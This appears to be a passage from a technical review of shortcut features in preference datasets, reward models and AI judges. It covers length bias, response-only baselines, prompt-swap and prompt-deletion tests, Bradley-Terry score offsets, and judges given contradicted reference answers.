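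Gardner and colleagues give the example of the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually goes with praise, but it can also appear after "not" or in a sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader works out the meaning from the context. A classifier that has learned to count "amazing" as positive has learned how often reviewers use the word in each way. They accept that this helps classify real reviews accurately, but object that the correlation makes the dataset a poor test of whether a machine understands language.

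They also show why almost no dataset meets the standard. Imagine that someone writing examples starts from a balanced supply but discards a share $r$ of those in which "amazing" goes with a negative label, because they seem odd. The probability that a remaining example with "amazing" is positive is:

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If the writer discards half of the odd ones, the probability is two-thirds. Collecting more data in the same way leaves it at two-thirds but makes the bias easier to detect. With a threshold of two standard errors, a word that appears 100 times must occur with one label 60% of the time to stand out from chance, while a word that appears 10,000 times needs only 51%. In SNLI, the test picked out even "for" and "to" as signs of the neutral label. When a model trained on SNLI was given a single word as its entire input, it put more probability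 on a label if the word was strongly associated with that label than if it was weakly associated. The difference was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points, depending on the label. One-word inputs are nothing like the training data, though, so the size of this effect on whole sentences is uncertain.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that the rule treats very different correlations alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so in reviews such as "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive labels. Changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't affect the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" comes from what people happened to write about and may vanish in another set of reviews, whereas the correlation with "amazing" comes from the word's meaning.

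Using a small artificial grammar, Eisenstein proves that a feature can predict the label without affecting it, as "pizza" does, and can also affect the label without predicting it. If "was" and "wasn't" are equally common before both "delicious" and "disappointing", neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, although changing either one reverses it. The grammar satisfies Gardner and colleagues' rule only when it is perfectly balanced in this way, which Eisenstein expects to be extremely rare in richer language. He concludes that someone with knowledge of the task has to decide which correlations are harmful.

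*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that many features researchers call spurious affect the label, so a model should not ignore them. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) points out that if single words count as spurious, some combinations of words should too, because a model that can use single words can also use those combinations. It is then hard to say which features a model should be allowed to use.

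For preference data, Eisenstein's view is the more useful one. A helpfulness label is supposed to depend on grammar, accuracy and completeness, so a dataset in which none of these predicted the winner would describe people's preferences poorly. Editing a response can help show which features affect the label. If a developer corrects garbled grammar and annotators then prefer the response, grammar affects the label. If the developer adds a paragraph that repeats earlier content and annotators like the response no better, length alone doesn't affect the label, even if longer responses win more often because they tend to be more complete.

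Longer answers may tend to be more complete in the preference data, but during reinforcement learning a language model can write longer answers that are no more complete.

### A preference test that never needed the video

*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually thorough check of EmoPrefer, a preference dataset of short video clips. Each clip has two written descriptions of the emotions in it and a label for the one a person found more accurate. MER2026, an emotion recognition competition, uses the dataset to test whether models can predict the human choice. The video corresponds to the prompt, since nobody can tell which description is more accurate without seeing the clip.

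The larger version of the dataset, EmoPrefer-V2, has 2,096 pairs, each labeled by one annotator. Yang and colleagues removed 471 ties, leaving 1,625. Seven AI systems wrote the descriptions, and the two in a pair always come from different systems. Without using the descriptions, the video or the sound, they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on 18 features that record only the lengths of the descriptions and which systems wrote them. They compared it with judges they had fine-tuned from 7-billion-parameter models on the same data.

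The scores below are weighted F1, which averages over the two possible answers. Random guessing gets about 50. The length-matched pairs differ by less than 15% in length. The last column covers the pairs in which the annotator preferred the description from the system that wins less often.

| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 length-matched pairs | 552 pairs won by the weaker system |
|---|---|---|---|
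| Lengths only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Systems only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Lengths and systems | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Text judge, fine-tuned | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Audio-visual judge, fine-tuned | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Audio-visual judge, not fine-tuned | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |

The 18 features scored 65.8 (95% interval 63.2 to 68.2), and the fine-tuned judge with video and sound scored 66.8 (64.4 to 69.1). The intervals overlap so much that the data don't show that the judge is better. Length explains little of this result, because the identity of the two systems does almost as well without length.

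The judges don't receive the systems' names, but they can identify the systems from their writing. A simple classifier based on word frequencies matched descriptions to the right system, out of seven, 99.5% of the time, where chance is 14.3%. Annotators also prefer some systems much more often than others, with win rates from 32% to 79%. Always picking the system with the higher win rate agrees with the annotator on 66% of pairs. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the names, the regression that used only names fell to 47.3, so it had no other source of information.

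When the annotator preferred the system with the lower win rate, the trained judges still chose the usual winner on 63% to 80% of pairs. This is better evidence about the judges than the regression's score, because it measures their own decisions. But some of these labels are probably mistakes, since each comes from one person and the pairs in which a weaker system won include those in which someone misjudged or clicked the wrong button. On those pairs, a judge that carefully compared both descriptions with the video would also choose the usual winner.

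Extra input made little difference. On the length-matched pairs, the text judge and the audio-visual judge were statistically indistinguishable. Going from 12 to 16 video frames changed nothing, and a judge with 8 frames and no sound scored 65.0, which is striking for a test of emotion recognition. A judge trained to reason in writing before answering did worse, at 58.9. The labels in an older, smaller version of the dataset, which has only two systems, are even easier to predict without the content. Predicting from either lengths or names alone scored 79.7.

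Yang and colleagues also trained a text judge to produce a score unrelated to length or to the systems' win rates. That score was close to chance, at 50.5. They caution that this training may have removed real quality along with style. A system that describes emotions more accurately will win more often, so its name will predict the labels because its descriptions are better. The result for the judge without fine-tuning is ambiguous in the same way. That judge had no access to the labels, yet its choices followed the win rates on 64% of the pairs whose labels contradicted them. It may favor the same styles as the annotators, or both may favor better descriptions.

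The audit therefore doesn't show that the annotators ignored the videos, and Yang and colleagues don't say that they did. They conclude that a model can reach the current scores without checking either description against the clip. This kind of benchmark can rank the seven systems, since win rates are enough for that, but it can't show that a judge can tell whether a particular description fits its video. Giving the trained judges the wrong video would have tested more directly whether they use it, but the audit doesn't report this test. For future datasets, Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the wins between each pair of systems, matching lengths, and collecting several annotators' opinions on each pair.

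### Balancing out position and length

Another 2026 benchmark, *JudgeSense*, tests whether AI judges change their verdicts when someone rewords their instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tried to remove such shortcuts from it in advance. Two of its four tasks ask the judge to choose between texts. In one, the judge picks the passage more relevant to a query, and in the other, the response that people preferred. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang ran three rules that involve no judgment.

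| Rule | Relevance | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the first text | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Choose the longer text | 48.2% | 50.8% |
| Choose the text that shares more words with the query | 54.0% | – |

The position result follows from including every pair in both orders. An earlier version of the benchmark always put the correct text first, so a judge that answered "A" every time got a perfect score. The 54.0% for shared words is consistent with chance, but 252 comparisons are too few to rule out a small real clue.

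Length was harder to balance. The preference pairs come from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions with human votes, where annotators chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. Bellibatlu and colleagues kept equal numbers of pairs in which the longer and the shorter response had won. In an earlier build, they chose which pairs to drop by how decisive the vote was, which left unanimous votes in only 16% of the pairs in one group and 54% in the other. A judge that was good at clear cases and poor at close ones would then have seemed to have a length bias. In the final version, they also matched the two groups on votes, and each has 49 unanimous pairs. Balancing length removed 102 pairs and left 130.

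These rules score near 50%, so the shortcuts they represent don't work on these pairs. A trained response-only model might still use others, such as the tone of one chatbot, but 130 pairs are too few to train such a model. It should also detect real differences in quality, which balancing length doesn't remove. A judge could therefore score well on these pairs without reading the questions, though not by counting words.

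### Length rules on chat data

Most published figures for general chat data concern length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets. WebGPT has human preferences between long answers to questions. Stack has answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, following hidden instructions to make one of them worse. The researchers measured how often the longer response won and trained reward models on each dataset. They then discarded pairs until longer and shorter winners were balanced, and trained new reward models on the remaining pairs.

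| Dataset | Longer response wins | Reward model accuracy | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation of score with length | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Always picking the longer response captures a little under half of each reward model's advantage over guessing on Stack and RLCD, and about half on WebGPT. The reward models came to depend surprisingly strongly on length. In WebGPT, the longer response wins only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the trained model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among responses to the same question. Checking only the dataset would therefore understate the problem.

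Singhal and colleagues trace this to what happened during training. The models stayed unsure about most pairs and became confident on only a few, mostly those where the longer response was labeled better. When a model was confident and wrong, it had usually favored the longer response. Balancing the data removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but hardly changed it on RLCD. Accuracy fell on all three, though this may be partly because there were fewer pairs to train on.

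Singhal and colleagues also tried length as the entire reward in reinforcement learning, giving the highest reward to responses near a target length. AI annotators compared the trained models' responses with the original model's. On WebGPT, the model trained on length won 56% of comparisons and the one trained on the learned reward model won 58%. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. The annotators may favor length, but that can't fully explain the results, because on WebGPT picking the longest of eight responses from the original model gave even longer text than training on length did and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a penalty for drifting too far from the original model helped the length-trained model write more descriptively.

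Length matters much less in some data. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, studied HH-RLHF, a widely used set of conversations from Anthropic. The longer reply won in 51.8% of one sample of 8,000 pairs and in 52.9% of the 8,552 test pairs. Kirin trained small classifiers on a language model's internal states as it read each reply, and they picked the preferred one 61% to 65% of the time. One classifier scores each reply separately, but it isn't a response-only baseline, because the language model had read the conversation before the reply. These results show that length explains little here, but not how much the prompt contributes. In the test data of *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the longer response is preferred somewhat more often, in 58% of pairs.

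Researchers appear to have published few response-only baselines for general chat preferences. Even a length-only score is hard to find for RewardBench, a popular test of reward models. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) comes closest. It subtracts a length penalty from the scores of existing reward models, which notably improved their results on RewardBench. Many of those models must have been scoring long responses too highly, at least by the benchmark's labels. But the improvement depends on the models as well as the data, so it doesn't show how well someone could predict RewardBench's labels from the responses alone, or from their lengths alone.

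The missing experiment would take few resources by current standards. It needs two reward models of the same kind, one trained with prompts and one without, and ideally human ratings of the responses alone to set a floor. Kirin's corrections to his own earlier work show how easily such an experiment could go wrong. His first version reported 95.2% accuracy for a classifier that he had always tested with the preferred reply first. With the order reversed, the same classifier scored 19.2%, and averaging its scores over both orders gave 64.7%. Another of his classifiers had scored 84.5% on examples derived from its own training pairs, but a corrected evaluation on new pairs gave 61.5%. A response-only baseline needs an even stricter separation of training and test data, because the same response can appear in several pairs. If those pairs are split between the training and test sets, the model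 can score well by remembering which responses won.

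## Do trained reward models use the prompt?

Two studies of trained reward models seem to have opposite results. In February 2025, Xu and colleagues deleted the question from the input of math reward models, and the models still picked out correct solutions almost as well. In late 2026, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired chatbot responses with the wrong prompts, and the scores from six reward models fell sharply.

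### Mathematics solutions without their questions

Xu and colleagues used four reward models trained on solutions marked right or wrong. Each one estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Two are Skywork-o1 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and two are 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Both Skywork models and one of the Llama models score every step of a solution, and for these the researchers used the last step's score. The problems came from five sets, ranging from GSM8K's school word problems to OlympiadBench's competition problems.

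One experiment tested how much each part of the input affects the score. The smaller Skywork model scored 32 sampled solutions to every question, once with the full input and once with part of it missing. Deleting the question generally changed the scores less than deleting half of the solution did. Among the deletions, leaving only the final answer changed the scores most. Pairing the solution with another problem's question changed the scores more than deletion did, and putting random numbers into the question changed them most of all, especially on GSM8K.

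The order of the solutions also changed little. For sets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 solutions to the same question, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the original scores and the scores after each edit. Deleting the question gave the highest correlation at every set size. However, rank correlation reflects every change of order, including swaps between two correct solutions, which don't affect whether the system picks a correct one.

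Best-of-n accuracy measures that directly. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four problem sets. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model wrote the solutions for the Skywork rows, and a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model wrote them for the Llama rows.

| Reward model | n | No selection | With question | Question deleted | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
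| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, scores the whole solution | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scores each step | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

In the first row, which Xu and colleagues emphasize, deleting the question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. But selection by the reward model had raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, so the deletion removed about a fifth of that gain. With four solutions per question instead of 16, it removed half the gain, lowering accuracy from 66.2% to 65.3%. On GSM8K, the solution writer already gets about 96% of the questions right by itself, so a reward model can add little accuracy.

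Differences this small are also noisy. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, deleting the question raised the smaller Skywork model's accuracy from 85.4% to 86.0%, a difference of three problems. Deleting it lowered the larger Skywork model's accuracy by 2 points on MATH500 but raised it by 2.6 points on another set, and these changes nearly cancelled in the average.

The Llama rows are a better test because selection raises accuracy much more in them. The reward model that scores whole solutions raised accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 points without it, so deleting the question removed 29% of the gain. On GSM8K alone, accuracy was 54.0% without selection, 74.7% with the full input and 68.6% with the question deleted.

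### Does this mean the questions matter little?

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is consistent, not whether it solves the problem. To see how far the results support this, suppose a shop sells pens for €3 each and gives a sixth pen free with every five. A customer takes 12 pens. One solution reads, "The customer pays for 10 pens, and 10 × 3 = 40." A reader can tell that this is wrong without seeing the question. Another reads, "12 × 3 = 36." The arithmetic is correct but the solution ignores the offer, so a reader needs the question to find the mistake.

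If most of the wrong solutions in the experiment contained bad arithmetic or broken logic, a perfect marker would also do well without the questions. Many solutions also restate the problem. The experiment doesn't separate solutions that misread the question from those that go wrong later, so it can't show how the reward models handle the cases where the question matters most.

The swapped questions are evidence against the strongest reading of the conclusion, that reward models ignore the question. A model that did so would make the same choices whatever question it received, but swapping the question eliminated the entire gain from selection for both Llama models and nearly all of it for the larger Skywork model. This is roughly what we would expect from a competent marker. If the question is about trains, all eight solutions about pens are wrong, and the small remaining differences between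 their scores no longer indicate which one correctly answers the original question.

The random numbers point the same way, although the reward model may only have detected that the numbers no longer matched.

### Chatbot responses with the wrong prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on preference pairs and three on numerical ratings. They used 519 prompts, each with two responses, from HelpSteer2, a dataset of chatbot responses that people rated for helpfulness. They scored every response under its own prompt and under four of the other prompts, drawn at random. If the prompt made no difference, a response would score highest under its own prompt 20% of the time.

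The table shows how often it did. The other columns give the wrong-prompt margin, in standard deviations, for three kinds of replacement prompt.

| Reward model | Learned from | Own prompt scored highest | Margin, random prompts | Margin, prompts with similar words | Margin, related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | Pairs | 99% | 3.16 | 3.09 | 2.16 |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama) | Pairs | 98% | 3.60 | 3.38 | 2.55 |
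| Tulu 3 | Pairs | 88% | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 99% | 3.65 | 3.24 | 1.90 |
| URM | Ratings | 99% | 3.25 | 3.11 | 2.16 |
| DPA | Ratings | 94% | 3.37 | 2.94 | 1.77 |

These effects are large. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning moved the scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average, so the models were not just reacting to unfamiliar wording. The models could tell apart prompts with similar words almost as easily as random ones, perhaps because the closest match among 519 varied prompts is often still about a different topic.

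The related tasks are a harder test. For each original prompt, a language model wrote three new prompts on the same subject that asked for something different. The margins shrank for every model, but the original prompt still scored highest for 94% to 97% of responses, compared with 25% by chance. For DPA and the Llama-based Skywork model, part of this margin comes from the prompts themselves, since both also tended to score the original prompt higher when the response was a stock reply.

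The margins were even smaller when the new prompt asked for only part of the original request. They ranged from 0.70 to 1.29, and the original prompt scored highest for 69% to 79% of responses. The smaller margins aren't necessarily a fault, because a response that answers a whole request usually answers part of it too.

The prompt also includes the earlier turns of a conversation. For 163 prompts with several turns, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski deleted everything before the user's last message. Across 17 reward models and AI judges, the final response's score changed by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations. Some of these responses may make little sense without the history, so a careful grader's scores should change too.

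### The missing end marker

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the random swaps after removing the token that marks the end of the text. URM's margin fell from 3.25 to 0.28, the Qwen-based Skywork model's from 3.16 to 0.51, and ArmoRM's from 3.64 to 0.68. Tulu 3's margin halved, and the Llama-based Skywork model's fell from 3.60 to 2.22. DPA's format has no such token, so its margin stayed the same. Removing the token that marks the start of the text barely changed any model's margin.

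A likely explanation is that reward models learn to give a meaningful score only at the end marker. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, points out that the usual training uses only the model's output at the final token. He trained seven standard reward models and compared their scores for the two responses in each pair, both at the end and halfway through. The models picked the better response 84% to 94% of the time at the end, but only 48% to 60% of the time halfway through (chance is 50%).

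In a second experiment, Nikulkov trained models to predict the final score at every token, and the best one reached 88.9% at the halfway point. The first half of a response is therefore quite informative, but standard models don't learn to score it. Without the end marker, an experimenter reads the score at the last ordinary word or punctuation mark, where the model's output may mean very little.

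One safeguard is to check, before editing any prompts, that the reward model reproduces its published benchmark results. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this for seven models in twelve comparisons, and every score was within one point of the published one.

### Scores under a generic prompt

For a closer comparison with Xu and colleagues' deletion test, we need to know whether chat reward models can still tell good responses from bad ones when the prompt contains no information about the task.

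Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used HelpSteer, an older dataset in which each of 378 prompts has four responses rated from 0 to 4. They compared responses to the same prompt and measured the slope of the score against the human rating. A slope of 0.5 means that a response rated one standard deviation higher scores half a standard deviation higher on average, and a slope of 0 means that scores don't rise or fall with the ratings.

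| Reward model | Own prompt | Generic prompt | Random wrong prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama) | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| URM | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| DPA | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Every model lost more than half of its agreement with the raters under the generic prompt. URM and the Llama-based Skywork model even gave lower scores to the better responses. One possible reason is that a detailed answer to a specific request is an odd reply to "Please respond.", while a vague answer fits it fairly well. ArmoRM and DPA were trained on HelpSteer ratings, which may be why their slopes are the steepest.

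On HelpSteer2 the slopes fell less sharply, from between 0.27 and 0.53 with the original prompts to between 0.07 and 0.23 with the generic one, so all six models still preferred the better responses to some extent. Tulu 3 kept about three-quarters of its slope, while URM kept only about an eighth. A reward model's ability to judge responses without the prompt evidently depends on both the model and the data.

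### The offset that training leaves free

A swap or a deletion can change a score in a way that has nothing to do with how well the response fits the prompt. The usual training on preference pairs doesn't determine how high a reward model's scores should be for one prompt compared with another. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to one prompt, so any offset $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone cancels. With $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$:

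$$r'(x, y_c) - r'(x, y_r) = r(x, y_c) + c(x) - r(x, y_r) - c(x) = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

More data wouldn't help, because each new pair also compares two responses to one prompt. The training loss is the same whether $c(x)$ is 0, 5 or −20.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model, treats two such reward functions as equivalent. It also shows that they lead to the same result in reinforcement learning. The usual objective rewards high scores but penalizes the language model for drifting away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy, meaning the best set of probabilities for the responses, is:

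$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y')/\beta}}$$

Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula for the ideal policy by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the policy stays the same. In practice, a badly chosen $c(x)$ can still make training less stable.

The offset does matter when a developer compares responses to different prompts. In this invented example, people rated three responses to each of two prompts, and the last column adds 3 to every score under the second prompt.

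| Prompt | Response | Human rating | Score | Score with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | B | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | C | 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | D | 2 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | E | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | F | 0 | −2.5 | 0.5 |

With either set of scores, best-of-3 picks A for the first prompt and D for the second, and the probability that D beats E is about 0.82. But the offset matters if the developer keeps the three highest-scoring of all six responses as training data. The original scores select A, B and D, with an average rating of 3.0. The scores with the offset select D, A and E, and the average falls to 2.33. A fixed threshold would have the same problem, since only A and B originally score above 0.8, but D and E also do once the offset is added.

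For reward models that learn from ratings, by contrast, adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes the loss. If people rate the responses to a prompt at about 3 and the model's scores average 8, the usual squared-error loss penalizes the gap. The same is true of models that learn to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

The training loss can also affect the wrong-prompt margin. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs with a rating loss and with the Bradley-Terry loss. The rating loss gave larger average margins, 2.75 versus 2.00 at 1.7 billion parameters and 2.51 versus 1.88 at 0.6 billion. Its margin was also larger when both losses used the same training settings. Neither loss was trained on responses under the wrong prompt, so the margins presumably come from what the underlying language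 models had already learned about which responses suit which prompts.

### Are real offsets arbitrary?

The algebra allows any offset, but the offsets in real reward models seem to follow a pattern. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models and averaged the scores for each prompt. They then fitted a simple linear model to half of the prompts to predict these averages from the prompt alone. For one reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variation on the other half, depending on which language model wrote the responses.

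Some of this variation is real, because a language model answers some kinds of prompts better than others. But if the reward model had also added a large random offset to each prompt, the averages would have been hard to predict. Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the regularity, both of which they describe as speculation. A reward model is trained on many prompts with only a few responses to each, so a single scale for all of them may be the easiest to learn. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low ratings whatever the prompt, which would help put different prompts on the same scale.

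Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether these prompt-level differences are useful by removing them. For each HelpSteer prompt, they generated twelve extra responses, averaged their scores, and subtracted the average from each rated response's score. This leaves the order of responses to the same prompt unchanged. They then kept the top 30% of all responses.

Randomly selected responses would have had an average helpfulness of 2.83 on the scale from 0 to 4. Selecting by the original scores gave averages between 3.20 and 3.33, and subtracting the baselines lowered these by 0.07 to 0.33. For the Qwen-based Skywork model, this removed nearly three-quarters of the gain from selection. The differences between prompts therefore contained information about which prompts had received better answers, even in the models that were not trained to provide it.

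### How much of the variation lies between prompts

The between-prompt variance share measures how strongly scores cluster by prompt. It divides the variance of the prompts' underlying average scores by the total variance:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The share would be 0 if every prompt had the same average score, and 1 if scores differed between prompts but not among responses to the same prompt. Estimates can be slightly negative because the calculation subtracts the differences between prompt averages expected by chance. In the invented example above, the share is 0.41 for the original scores and −0.08 after adding the offset.

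On HelpSteer2, the six reward models had shares between 0.34 and 0.64, while the human ratings had a share of −0.01, which suggests that the models add offsets that people don't. The evidence is weaker on HelpSteer, where the human share was 0.26 and the shares for 18 reward models and AI judges ranged from 0.45 to 0.65. Only one person rated each HelpSteer response, and random disagreement between raters lowers the human share. Correcting for it gives estimates from 0.32 to 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of the raters, so the gap between people and models may be quite small there. The two datasets also differ in their raters, rating procedures and sources of responses.

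A high share doesn't prove that the reward model uses the prompt either. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every HelpSteer2 prompt with the same generic one, the shares for the six models were still between 0.44 and 0.59. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other in subject, difficulty and style, so their scores cluster even if the reward model never sees that prompt. Adjusting for response length made little difference.

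The share can also stay nearly the same when the scores change a lot. The Llama-based Skywork model had a share of 0.45 with the original prompts and 0.44 with the generic one. But the correlation between the two sets of prompt averages was only 0.13, so different groups of responses scored highly in each case.

### Picking the best reward model

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested three ways of choosing the most useful of nine reward models on HelpSteer, again keeping the top 30% of responses. They picked one model for its accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, one for the largest wrong-prompt margin and one for the lowest between-prompt share. None of the three was the best model. The responses these models selected averaged 0.04 to 0.09 points lower in helpfulness than the best model's, a modest loss compared with the gain over random selection of around 0.4 to 0.5.

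The share is unreliable because applying the same increasing function to every score, such as squaring scores that are all positive, can change the share without changing which responses a developer keeps. In the invented example, the offset brought the share close to 0 and made the selection worse.

Accuracy on pairs can mislead in a similar way. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models on HelpSteer ratings with and without the part of the loss that teaches each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained without it ordered responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%). But the responses they selected across prompts had an average helpfulness of 3.23, against 3.35 for the models trained with it.

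The opposite mistake is to choose a grader for best-of-n by how well its scores agree with reference labels across prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports an AI judge whose scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over 5,000 prompts, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. When the judge picked the best of four responses, it achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought.

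### How far the studies agree

Every reward model in both studies depended on the prompt to some extent. Swapping the question made the mathematics models' choices much worse in most comparisons, and swapping the prompt lowered the chat models' scores and weakened their agreement with human raters.

The mathematics and chat models respond differently when the prompt is missing. Without the question, the two Llama-based mathematics models kept 71% and 77% of their gain from selection. Under a generic prompt, the chat models kept less than half of their agreement with raters on HelpSteer, and some kept none. These are different measures, but the contrast is large enough to need an explanation.

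The most plausible explanation is that a worked solution contains much of what a reader needs to check it, whereas a chat response often doesn't. A generic prompt may also clash with the response in a way that a deleted question doesn't. Training data could contribute too, since the mathematics models learned from correct and incorrect solutions and the chat models from people's opinions. Testing both kinds of reward model with both deleted and generic prompts would help separate these explanations, as would comparing solutions that restate the problem with solutions that don't.

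Neither study measures how well people could judge the responses without the prompt. A mathematics teacher could reject many wrong solutions without seeing the question, so keeping 71% of the gain may be reasonable. Xu and colleagues have shown that their reward models can provide much of their benefit without the question, but this doesn't show that the models don't use the question when they have it.

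A large margin under random prompts is equally limited evidence that a reward model makes close use of the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also report scores on RewardBench 2's Focus section, which tests whether a reward model picks out the on-topic answer. URM and the two Skywork models scored 94% to 97%, and Tulu 3 scored 51%. ArmoRM scored only 73%, although it had the largest random-prompt margin of the six models.

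## Do AI judges use the question, the reference answer, the rubric and the media?

Experimenters have removed or replaced the questions, reference answers, rubrics, source documents and recordings that AI judges receive. The judges usually did use the input being tested, but often not in the way their designers intended.

### Marking answers without the question

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check short answers for errors, then removed the question from its input. The answers came from HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct answers with made-up ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of wrong answers the judge flags and the share of correct answers it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Without the question, the judge's balanced accuracy rose by 0.145, from about 0.65 to about 0.79, although they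 had expected it to fall.

The judge wrongly flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and the answer, and 20% when it saw only the answer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to recall its own answer, which it then treated as the right one. If so, the judge used the question, and this made its verdicts worse. The two sets of instructions also differed slightly in wording, so the question may not explain the whole difference.

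A score of 0.79 without the question is suspicious, since nobody can normally check a short answer without its question. The made-up answers probably differ from the correct ones in style or length, or some answers restate enough of the question for the judge to check them.

The request matters more when it sets requirements for the response. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues used IFEval, a set of requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. The judge read each response without the request and wrote feedback, and the model that had written the response revised it. The share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise without feedback, the share rose to 87%, and with a correct list of the failed constraints it reached 90%. Feedback from a judge that saw the request but not the constraints lowered the share almost as much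 as feedback from one that saw neither. A judge that doesn't know the requirements still reports faults, and a model that acts on those reports can spoil parts of the response that were right.

### Reference answers that contradict what the judge knows

Developers often give a judge the correct answer so that it doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow that answer. They took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question, they prepared one response that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The judge had to decide whether a response was correct according to the reference it had received.

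The table gives the accuracy of five of the 13 judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, and PopQA, whose questions are mostly about people. The replacement references here are random answers from the same dataset.

| Judge | SciQ, original | SciQ, replaced | PopQA, original | PopQA, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 99.2% | 85.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 99.5% | 86.5% |
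| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

A judge that ignored the replaced reference and relied on its own knowledge would score close to 0%, because it would approve the true answer, which contradicts the reference, and reject the false one, which matches it. A judge that rejected both responses would score 50%. Accuracy dropped most on responses that matched the replaced reference; the judges often rejected these responses. This suggests that some judges approved a response only if it agreed with both the reference and their own knowledge.

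To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues also asked each judge the questions and, where its answer differed from the original reference, used that answer as a replacement reference. The judges' accuracy was then nearly the same with either reference, so they could compare a response with a reference but had trouble when the reference contradicted their own answers.

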